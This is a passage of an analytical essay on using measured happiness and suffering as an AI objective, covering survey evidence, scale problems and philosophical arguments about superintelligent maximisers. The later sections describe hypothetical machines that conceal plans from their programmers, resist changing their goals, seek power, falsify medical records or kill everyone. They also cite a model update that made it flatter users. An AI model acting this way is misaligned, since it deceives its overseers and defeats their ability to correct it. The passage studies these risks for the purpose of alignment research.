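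Both results can come from the same population. In an invented example, four people on $100,000 feel 45, 60, 70 and 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and four people on $200,000 feel 45, 63, 75 and 88. If everyone above 50 says yes to "were you happy?", both groups score 75%, because only the least happy person in each, at 45, says no. The average feeling is still four points higher in the richer group.

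Killingsworth's data showed something similar. The three researchers compared people at the same happiness rank within each income bracket, rather than comparing averages. The gains below, in points on the 100-point scale, are calculated from their published slopes.

| Position in the happiness ranking | Gain per doubling of income, below $100,000 | Gain per doubling, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
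| 5th percentile | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th percentile | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25th percentile | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35th percentile | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20%, the gains in happiness from higher income nearly disappear above $100,000, perhaps because the remaining causes of their unhappiness are bereavement, heartbreak or depression, while among the happiest the gains get larger. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the 2010 paper would have been right if it had described its results in terms of unhappiness.

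That resolution depends on where they split the data. Their $100,000 threshold is the 2010 study's figure adjusted for inflation, not an estimate from the data. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that their method also allows happiness to jump suddenly at the threshold, which they don't mention. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, the evidence for any flattening was weak. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the assumption of a single break but estimated its location. The best fit was between $175,000 and $250,000, and with the break at $200,000, happiness levelled off at every percentile he examined, including the happiest.

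So analyses of one dataset have found no plateau, a plateau for unhappy people, and a plateau for everyone. Only a little over 9% of the sample had incomes of $250,000 or more, and the data group those people into three brackets, so I would not draw strong conclusions about the shape of the curve at those incomes. Arslan and Bennedsen both warn that the question is still open.

Even with better measures, results are somewhat mixed. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people's feelings track GDP, both between countries and within them over time. It attributes weaker results elsewhere partly to earlier surveys measuring emotion too crudely. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites research that found no relationship between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey, and a replication in German data.

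In Killingsworth's sample, the correlation between average happiness and log income was only 0.09, and the median person on $250,000 was about five points happier than the median person on $15,000. The logarithm also affects how a machine maximising welfare would distribute money. Capra and Kniesner read the 2023 paper as evidence against the idea that extra income is worth less to richer people, which is often used to justify redistribution. Their reading seems to confuse dollar increases with percentage increases. If happiness rises in a straight line with log income, an extra dollar adds a tenth as much at $150,000 as at $15,000. Happiness rises more steeply among the happiest people, but Killingsworth and colleagues describe this as a small variation on a small effect, and it couldn't close a tenfold gap.

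### Whether one step on the scale equals another

To add up life satisfaction scores, a machine has to treat every step on the survey scale as equal, so that moving one person from 3 to 4 counts the same as moving another from 6 to 7. The survey doesn't guarantee that the steps are equal. People might need a much larger improvement to move from 9 to 10 than from 5 to 6, or different people might use the numbers differently.

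Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that the problem can affect even the question of which of two groups is happier. They consider surveys where people choose between answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Each answer covers a range of underlying happiness, and the survey doesn't show where in that range a person falls.

The usual statistical method, ordered probit, assumes that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution. We can set the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" at 0, and the boundary between "pretty happy" and "very happy" at 1.

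| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated average | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55% | 25% | 20% | −0.18 | 1.95 |
| Group 2 | 55% | 30% | 15% | −0.14 | 1.21 |

The method estimates a higher average for group 2, even though group 1 looks happier, with more very happy people and no more unhappy ones. A column published by the World Economic Forum (2014) explains why, using an example with the same two averages. To fit the extra very happy people, the method has to assume a wider spread of happiness in group 1, which also lowers its estimates for the group's unhappiest members.

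Replacing each person's happiness x with eˣ stretches the scale. Everybody stays in the same order and gives the same answers, so we can't tell from the survey which version is right. But the average becomes 2.2 for group 1 and 1.6 for group 2, so group 1 is again the happier group.

How much stretching does a reversal take? Suppose we replace x with e^(cx), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. If the group with the higher average has the smaller variance, the ranking reverses when

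c > 2 × (difference in averages) / (difference in variances)

For these two groups, c only has to exceed 0.1, which makes each unit of happiness worth about 11% more than the unit below it. That would be hard to rule out. If the averages differed by 1 and the variances by 0.1, c would have to exceed 20, and each unit would be worth more than 400 million times as much as the one below. So showing that a reversal is theoretically possible means little until somebody has checked how much distortion it requires.

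Bond and Lang replicated nine well-known findings, including ones about whether marriage and children make people happier and how happiness compares across countries. They report that none holds without some assumption about how happiness is distributed. For example, a US programme helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods, but whether it made them happier depends on whether happiness is normally or log-normally distributed.

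The largest empirical reply asks how people really use these scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran experiments and found that people's use of them departs only mildly from equal steps. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers under various departures. The direction of effects and their statistical significance largely survived, but their relative sizes did not, and even modest departures changed the implied trade-offs considerably. (In a 2025 version by Kaiser and Lepinteur, with just over 30,000 estimates, statistical inference was unreliable too, so that part of the reply is less settled.)

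A machine could often learn from surveys whether a programme makes people happier. To choose between programmes when maximising W, it also has to know how much happier it makes them, compared with what other people lose, and estimates of these amounts are fragile.

### How people trade one level of satisfaction for another

Even if people space the numbers on a scale evenly, they may not value each step equally. For example, you can agree that 0°C to 10°C is the same size step as 10°C to 20°C and still pay more for the first. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested this on about 300 people in the UK.

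Researchers described five imaginary lives to participants, from someone with a job, family and sports they love to someone who is too ill to work and always lonely. Participants typically rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. They then chose between a certain life and a gamble, such as keeping the life rated 6 or accepting a medical treatment that could lead to either the life rated 8 or the one rated 4. The researchers lowered the chance of the worse outcome from one in two to as little as one in a million, stopping when the participant accepted the gamble.

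If someone is indifferent when the chance of the bad outcome is p, then

importance of the loss / importance of the gain = (1 − p) / p

A ratio of 1 would mean that the steps up and down matter equally. Across the gambles that didn't involve death, the median participant had a ratio of 2.2 for their own life. When participants imagined choosing a policy for a whole society, the median was 4.0. Neither ratio was clearly related to political views.

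These ratios are rough estimates, despite the decimal point. A person who refuses a one-in-two risk and accepts one in five gets a ratio of 2.2 by interpolation, but the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The study also used hypothetical choices, and people tend to exaggerate small probabilities. Still, the ratios multiply along the scale, so for someone with a ratio of 2.2 in every gamble, moving from 2 to 4 matters about ten times as much as moving from 8 to 10.

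A country's average can be a misleading target. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that their participants would consider the UK's distribution only as good as one in which everybody had the same score, between 5.7 and 7.0 depending on the method. Allowing for a typical tendency to exaggerate small probabilities reduces the gap between this score and the average to 0.3–0.7 points.

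### Suffering and the neutral point

The evidence suggests that suffering is partly separate from happiness, so a single scale may not be enough for W. In Kahneman and Deaton's survey, the correlation between positive and blue affect was −0.38, so each accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. Religious people reported more positive affect but no less worry and sadness. In *Income and Well-Being*, living in a richer county was associated with less negative emotion but not with more happiness.

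Defining S as pain would not work well either. Anderson and colleagues point out that a woman in labour can be in severe pain and extremely happy, and that an athlete may be proud of a workout that hurts. A machine that subtracted all pain would try to spare people experiences they value partly because of the hardship involved.

Experience sampling often asks a single question, such as "How do you feel right now?", which leaves respondents to weigh good feelings against bad ones. Somebody who is both exhausted and delighted has to combine the two into one number. They aren't asked how they weighted each feeling, and the weights may change by the evening.

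A single scale also needs a neutral point, where happiness ends and suffering begins. If k is 1 and the population is fixed, moving this point doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score. With any other k, moving it can change the ranking. Suppose k is 3, one policy raises a person from 3 to 4, and another raises a person from 7 to 9. If the neutral point is 5, the first policy removes one unit of suffering and is worth 3, so it beats the second, which is worth 2. If the neutral point is 2, neither person is suffering, and the second policy wins by 2 to 1.

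On Killingsworth's scale, which runs from "very bad" to "very good", the midpoint is a natural choice for the neutral point, and roughly 15% of people fell below it on average. Happiness scores in his sample were approximately normally distributed, so moving the neutral point up by one standard deviation would put nearly half of the people on the suffering side.

Life satisfaction scales are less clear, because 0 means "not at all satisfied" and no label says where a life becomes bad. Some researchers look for the level at which people consider living no better than being dead. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mukuria and colleagues in which people rated some states of health and well-being as worse than dead, so zero on such a scale is not the worst that can happen. But a life can contain a lot of suffering and still be one its owner would much rather keep. The level at which life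 is barely preferable to death and the level at which experience turns unpleasant are different quantities, and a designer could easily confuse them. (The first also bears on whether adding people to a population improves it.)

### What k would have to be

Suppose a welfare machine can choose policy A, with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, or policy B, with 60 of happiness and 2 of suffering. A is better by 40 units of happiness and worse by 8 of suffering, so

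W(A) − W(B) = 40 − 8k

A wins if k is below 5, and B wins if it is above 5. To choose between them, the designers only need to know which side of 5 k falls on.

The table uses Cooper and colleagues' ratios as if they were exchange rates. The ratios indicate roughly how much people vary when weighing bad outcomes against good ones, but they do not measure k, because losses and gains in life satisfaction are not the same as suffering and pleasure.

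| Ratio used as k | Value | W of policy A | W of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life, median participant | 2.2 | 78 | 55.6 |
| Society, median participant | 4.0 | 60 | 52 |
| Society, lower quartile | 1.8 | 82 | 56.4 |
| Society, upper quartile | 13.7 | −37 | 32.6 |

Both medians favour A. But at least a quarter of participants would favour B when choosing for society, and for them A is worse than a world with no happiness and no suffering. In choices about their own lives, at least three-quarters had a ratio of 4.0 or less, which favours A. Designers therefore have to decide whose caution to use before they decide how much caution is reasonable. The median ratio from the gambles in which a policy might kill people was 30.6, which strongly favours B.

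Errors in H and S also change the value of k at which the two policies tie. If the machine's estimates of A's happiness and suffering could each be wrong by 10%, that value could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.1.

Asking people to compare past pain and pleasure introduces another error, because they tend to judge an experience by its worst moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. For example, suppose a medical procedure hurts at 8 out of 10 for ten minutes, and a longer version adds five minutes at 3 out of 10. The longer version contains more pain, 95 point-minutes against 80. But somebody who averages the peak and the end would rate the longer version 5.5 and the shorter one 8, and would prefer the longer one, so a k estimated from that person's choices would reward adding pain.

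One could correct for such biases, but Cooper and colleagues note that this is politically difficult, because it is bold for a government to tell voters, based on a statistical model, that their real preferences differ from the ones they stated. It would be at least as bold for a machine to tell people this.

### Well-being as a target for AI

Several proposals from 2026 would judge AI systems by what happens to people's lives, though none of them amounts to maximising W.

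Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's life over the longer term, beyond how it makes them feel. Their proposed optional chatbot mode could track self-regulation, the quality of relationships and the accuracy of beliefs, as well as regret and progress towards goals. They argue validated psychological questionnaires already exist for several of these. Developers would add constraints against harm to other people and evaluate whole series of conversations instead of single answers, which partly addresses the timing problem that made thumbs-up ratings a poor proxy. The scale problem remains, because a developer who trains on questionnaire scores needs to know how much progress towards a goal makes up for a damaged friendship.

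Ruan and colleagues list six goods: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would combine surveys with behavioural and administrative data to estimate a system's effect on these goods, relative to what would have happened without the system. They then compare that effect with the resources and risks involved, and call this Return on Flourishing. Their safeguards are meant to prevent a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. W has no such protection, because at a fixed k enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Ruan and colleagues stress that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and that it is not a ready-made reward function. That caution seems right to me, because relative sizes are unreliable in the surveys the framework would use.

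The most direct challenge to a single welfare target comes from supporters of training AI for human flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to go beyond preventing harm and build systems that help people live well. They take living well to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. But they object to treating well-being as one objective to maximise, because they see it as "a domain in which persons author their own lives".

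Laukkonen and colleagues worry about paternalism, where a system could steer people towards its hidden assumptions about the good life and describe this as being for their benefit. They distinguish this from guidance that people have agreed to, as when a user asks a system to help them keep to their own long-term goals. In their view, people should be able to decide for themselves whether their assistant simply follows instructions or pushes them to develop. The researchers deny that this makes every preference equally good.

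A chatbot can do this fairly easily because it can use a different conception of well-being for each user, but a machine choosing between A and B can't, since everyone lives under the same policy. Laukkonen and colleagues would give communities control over their own systems and spread oversight among many institutions, so fewer people would live under an exchange rate they reject. This would help less with decisions that affect several communities, such as how to run a shared electricity grid, because somebody still has to choose one k or find a method that doesn't need one.

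## Philosophical arguments about maximising welfare on a large scale

The hospital software and the social media feeds chose among fairly ordinary options, but philosophers have also asked what would happen if a machine could bring about almost any state of the world. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that asks for a set of moral principles and then enforces them exactly as worded, throughout the universe and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, it would use every available resource to make copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience.

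The genie stands for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. The argument that such a machine would satisfy the words "maximise happiness" and defeat their purpose has four premises:

1. The machine picks whatever scores highest on its written definition of happiness, whether or not the programmers meant it.
2. No definition that anyone can write today covers everything people value.
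3. A powerful enough machine can reach states that score far higher than any ordinary one, and these states lack much of what the definition leaves out.
4. Nobody can stop the machine or correct the definition afterwards.

It follows that the machine creates a world with a very high score that people would not want.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) supports the premise about definitions by pointing out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer has to define it in terms of mathematical operations and locations in memory, and a philosopher's paraphrase such as "enjoyment of our potential" is no closer to such a definition. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes two ways to fail. In one, a machine told to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. In the other, which is more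 subtle, a machine creates a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

### Where ordinary cases stop being a guide

Muehlhauser and Helm consider several targets. In the table, the middle column contains invented illustrations and the last column gives their suggestions, which they don't claim are exact predictions.

| Target | With a health ministry's powers | With almost unlimited power |
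|---|---|---|
| More pleasure in human brains | Treat depression and chronic pain | Alter brains so that lying still feels as good as anything can |
| Stronger reward signals in any mind | Treat depression and chronic pain | Make trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the maximum |
| Less human suffering | Treat depression and chronic pain | Kill everyone painlessly |
| More satisfied human desires | Treat depression and chronic pain | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |

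The machine in the last row changes people's desires because that is easier than satisfying them. One person's desires often conflict with another's, and even a single person's can be inconsistent.

A ministry would get much the same advice under any of the four targets, so designers who tested them on a thousand ordinary decisions might find no reason to prefer one. The targets would lead to different recommendations once the machine could create minds or edit desires. Agreement on ordinary decisions is evidence only about similar situations, and the highest-scoring state may be unlike any the designers tested.

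The number of minds alone can have the same effect. Suppose the definition of H gives each simulated mind a billionth of the weight it gives a person, although the simulations feel nothing. With a million simulations, the error equals a thousandth of one person's happiness, and nobody would notice it. But some published estimates put the number of minds a single star could support at 10²⁵. The error would then equal the happiness of 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times the number alive today, and the machine would devote all its resources to the simulations.

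Some utilitarians would accept a universe of tiny blissful minds. Muehlhauser and Helm object that most of us recoil from such worlds, which suggests that we value more than pleasure. But our reactions to situations so far from our experience may be unreliable. Someone who still thinks, after reflection, that this universe would be the best possible one has found no error in defining the objective as pleasure.

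### Losing a single value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single human value can be enough to ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but no sense of boredom, and so replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't. He also considers a machine that values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he isn't sure such a machine is possible.

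How much is lost by neglecting one value depends on how values combine. Suppose five things matter, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a machine achieves 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. The value of the world is 0.8 if it is the average of the five scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky's claim requires something like the product for at least some values. He accepts that not every omission would be fatal, and he leaves most of the defence of his claim to his earlier posts.

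Leaving boredom out of an objective is a small error if measured by the number of words needed to correct it, but a huge one if measured by its effect on the score. A world of endless repetition would score near the top and be worth almost nothing to people. A proxy that is nearly right about every possible state is still safe to maximise, so it is misleading to say that "slightly wrong" values lead to disaster without saying how one measures the error.

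### Would the machine know what people meant?

A machine clever enough to rebuild the world would surely understand that its programmers didn't want it to. Bostrom himself suggests in his 2003 paper that a superintelligence could surpass humans at moral reasoning.

The usual answer is that a machine can understand an intention without being motivated to act on it. Suppose the programmers of W defined H as pleasant sensation, and the machine learns from books and conversations that they meant a good life. It can predict that its plan will horrify them. But it compares plans by their W scores, and the programmers' horror counts in W only as a brief unpleasant sensation. The prediction might also give the machine a reason to conceal the plan.

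*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on the final goals it could have. This is a claim about which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

The machine also has a reason not to correct its own goal. If an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would bring about less X, then switching is a bad plan by its current goal. Bostrom uses this argument to show that a friendly machine would stay friendly, but it applies equally to a machine with a mistaken goal.

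Designers could define the goal in terms of their intentions, so that the machine's understanding of those intentions affects what it does. Bostrom suggests asking it to estimate how we would judge outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memory and intelligence. Its behaviour would then improve as it learned more about people. Muehlhauser and Helm also favour targets based on idealised preferences. The designers still have to specify whose preferences count and what kind of reflection improves them, and prevent the machine from changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

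People also dispute how well the literal genie represents real systems. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine with an explicit utility function and set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day. A modern chatbot learns the concept of happiness from text and can respond sensibly to a vague request. This weakens the premise that a machine must work from a crude handwritten definition, but it doesn't show that training makes the machine pursue the concept it has learned. The GPT-4o update, for example, made the model flatter people, even though models of that kind can explain what is wrong with flattery.

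### Goals that have to be learned

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) thinks that learning a goal leaves room for ethics. He first argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program fully in advance. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never clip anything because no paper or people remain. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the paperclip maximiser becomes much less dangerous.

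A machine with a complex goal will have to learn what the goal is. This creates a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine revises its final goal to meet some further standard, then that standard was already its real final goal. If there is no further standard, the revision is arbitrary, so the machine hasn't learned anything.

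Petersen's solution is for the machine to look for the interpretation of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any one belief or desire as fixed. He thinks people do something similar. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company over money, it is hard to say whether he has acquired a new final goal or found a better means to the happiness he always wanted. If the distinction between final goals and means is blurred, a machine that reasons about how to achieve its goals is already partly reasoning about which goals to have.

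Petersen acknowledges an objection from Allan Gibbard, that a coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering. He replies that coherence, together with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour. Part of his argument is about coherence over time, and uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would book painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when Tuesday came he would be desperate to cancel and might have to be dragged to the hospital by thugs he had hired. Petersen argues that an agent in this kind of conflict with its future self is irrational even by Bostrom's standard, which gives agents a reason to keep their goals stable.

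This example shows only that some strange goals conflict with themselves over time, which is less than Petersen needs. A machine whose goal is identical blissful minds on every day of the week has no such conflict. If the machine also has to fit its goal to a large body of human judgements, it may well reach a humane interpretation, but that result would depend largely on the judgements, so their errors would matter again. The argument also leaves out very simple goals, such as "make the number in this memory location as large as possible", which need almost no interpretation.

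Petersen presents himself as a devil's advocate and claims only that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom thinks. Neither side has settled whether there is a sharp line between final goals and means, or how far coherence alone would constrain a machine's values.

### What scale changes

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each write their own definition of health, and each has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake. On average, ten hospitals make one. If one machine runs all 1,000 hospitals with a single definition that also has a 1% chance of being disastrously wrong, the average number affected is still ten. If harm adds up across hospitals, using one definition everywhere doesn't change the expected loss.

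The two approaches distribute the loss differently. With separate definitions, about 990 hospitals usually remain sound. They can treat the other hospitals' patients, and people can compare results to see what went wrong. With one definition, there is a 99% chance that no hospital fails and a 1% chance that they all do, leaving nothing to compare them with. Using several machines would restore some of this protection, but they might share errors, as reward models trained on the same comparisons can.

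Bostrom's 2003 paper gives reasons to expect this concentration. Once a developer has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing apart from hardware. The first superintelligence might also have no rival and be able to block any attempt to change its goal.

The ability to correct mistakes matters because it limits how long they do harm. If people have a 20% chance of fixing an error each year, it lasts five years on average, and if the chance is 0.1%, it lasts a thousand. An error that nobody can fix, such as the extinction of everyone who might have fixed it, has no such limit.

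Scale also increases the benefits. If a machine could make the world a million times better, an efficiency of 0.1% would still make it about a thousand times better. Bostrom similarly argues that if the benefits are large enough, even a tiny share would give each person a very long and very good life, so the exact division matters less than making sure everybody gets something. On this view, we should worry mostly about errors that reduce efficiency to nearly zero or below. A classical utilitarian, who wants the largest total of happiness minus suffering, would still regard the missing 99.9% as an enormous loss.

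### Comparing populations

A machine with this much power would also affect how many people exist, so W has to rank populations of different sizes. Suppose H is total happiness and nobody suffers. Ten billion people with 80 units of happiness each total 800 billion, but a trillion people with 1 unit each total a trillion. W ranks the larger population higher, although each life in it is barely worth living, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion.

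Maximising average happiness creates a different problem. If a million people each have a happiness of 100, adding another million at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding 1,000 people who are tortured, at −100, lowers it only to 99.8. Between these two options, a machine that maximised the average would add the tortured people.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that such problems can't all be avoided. One theorem has four conditions, each of which applies when everything else is equal:

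- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any group of people and any larger number of worse-off people needed to outweigh them. For any welfare level between the two groups' levels, some such number is large enough that giving everyone that middle level would be at least as good.
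- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everybody in it better off than everybody in the other, it is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives have positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

Each condition looks reasonable, but together they produce a circular ranking. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and welfare of 3 or less counts as very low.

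| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at 100 | | |
| The same people at 101, plus 100 million at 1 | No worse | Dominance Addition |
| 101 million at 2 | At least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 101 million at 3 | Better | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 1 million people at 100 | At least as good | Quality |

The population at 3 is therefore better than the original population, but the original is also at least as good as the population at 3, which is a contradiction.

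The theorem assumes that "better than" can rank any two populations and that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. W meets both assumptions and avoids the contradiction by violating Quality. Some philosophers accept this violation and conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build an answer like this into a powerful system while people disagree so much.

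He also argues that two common remedies don't work. The theorem still applies to a machine that learns its objective from people if the machine ends up with a complete ranking. Designers also can't fix the problem by adding total and average happiness at some exchange rate. If they choose a rate that gives the two equal importance for today's population, and new technology then allows a thousand times as many people, the average contributes only a thousandth as much as the total and hardly affects the machine's decisions.

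Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the machine can treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must do so for at least two comparisons in the circle, because if it left only one open, transitivity would settle it from the others. In the other version, the machine assigns a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one of the four comparisons, so their chances of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them has a chance of 25% or more. In a circle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one has a chance of 1/(n + 1) or more.

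The machine still has to act. It could ask for supervision unless one option is clearly more likely to be best, choose at random among the well-supported options, or do nothing. Eckersley acknowledges that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences. If the machine instead averages over the possible rankings, it is again maximising a fixed proxy.

He conjectures that powerful machines with certain and open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that machines with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture may be wrong, because power can be useful for many different goals, so a machine that is unsure which goal is right may still seek more of it.

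### Whether a closer definition is safer

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that a machine with nearly the right values could be more dangerous than one with completely wrong values. A paperclip maximiser might leave no people at all, but a machine that tried to fill the universe with happy people and got something important wrong might fill it with unhappy ones.

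Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss and gives two examples in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In the first, which he hopes is unrealistic, a hardware fault or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign of a perfect statement of human values, and the machine creates the worst world it can. If the sign of W were reversed, the machine would maximise suffering and minimise happiness, and a more accurate definition of suffering would make the result worse. The same error in a paperclip formula would only lead to fewer paperclips. Error-correcting memory and independent checks could make such an error very unlikely.

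His other example is somewhat more realistic. People ask a machine to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression or other severe mental illnesses. Their suffering would be far less intense than if the objective's sign were reversed, because the machine isn't optimising for suffering.

Tomasik also offers a rough calculation of the risk from a reversed sign. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A machine taught to minimise suffering can remove at most that millionth. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the sign will be reversed, so that the machine maximises suffering instead, the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. The same calculation is much less worrying for happiness, because if the future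 would by default contain little happiness, a reversed sign could remove only that small amount. He calls the calculation simplistic, and its starting figure is only a guess.

He describes the risk of a near miss as rising and then falling as work on human values improves. Without any such work, the machine's objective is nowhere near those values, and with perfect work it matches them. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how this could happen, with success worth 100 and a near miss −50.

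| Work on the definition | Gross error | Near miss | Success | Average value if a gross error is worth 0 | Average value if it is worth −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 99% | 1% | 0% | −0.5 | −30.2 |
| Some | 60% | 30% | 10% | −5 | −23 |
| A lot | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50 | 44 |

If a gross error creates no suffering, doing some work is worse than doing little. If it creates enough, more work is always better.

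It isn't clear which column is closer to the truth. Sotala and Gloor point out that a machine indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control their behaviour. Tomasik adds that a near-miss machine might at least avoid the worst agonies, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would stop it from running simulations that contained them. He has no firm view on which kind of machine is worse overall.

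Some safeguards aim only to avoid the worst outcomes. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) rests partly on the idea that avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one specific good one. Sotala and Gloor suggest a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The fallback goal needs to be chosen carefully, because if the goal were to reduce suffering, a rival machine could create suffering to blackmail the first one. They also discuss Yudkowsky's proposal never to give a machine a complete description of human values, so that if the sign of its objective were reversed, it wouldn't aim for anything worse than death.

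No simple formula is safest against every error. A machine that maximised H and ignored suffering would do less damage if the sign of its objective were reversed, but it might still create the mentally ill minds. A machine that only minimised S would have no reason to create them, but it might kill everyone.

### When the target is harmful

A machine built to minimise suffering can be dangerous even if it defines suffering correctly, because the objective itself is harmful. Suppose its designers first define suffering badly, as the amount of distress recorded in medical notes. The machine might falsify the notes, which people could survive. If the designers then correct the definition, the machine does exactly what they asked and kills everyone, so the better definition leads to a worse outcome.

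Even classical utilitarianism, which does value happiness, could justify terrible means. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If a machine used this figure and could launch its colonising robots a day earlier by running programs that suffer, it would gain more than 8 × 10¹⁸ potential lives. Only an extraordinary amount of suffering, or a very high k, would outweigh that.

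Targets that accurately reflect what people value today can also be harmful. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with our present, flawed values could amplify our moral blind spots and lock them in. Farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, often after keeping them in bad conditions. If this suffering matters as much as some philosophers believe, a machine that correctly identified and served current human preferences could continue an enormous harm.

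People's moral views have changed before. Sotala and Gloor mention that in Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought preventing "improper" dreams mattered more than relieving the pain. A machine that had learned those opponents' values perfectly, and could resist later attempts to change its goal, would still withhold anaesthetic from women in labour today.
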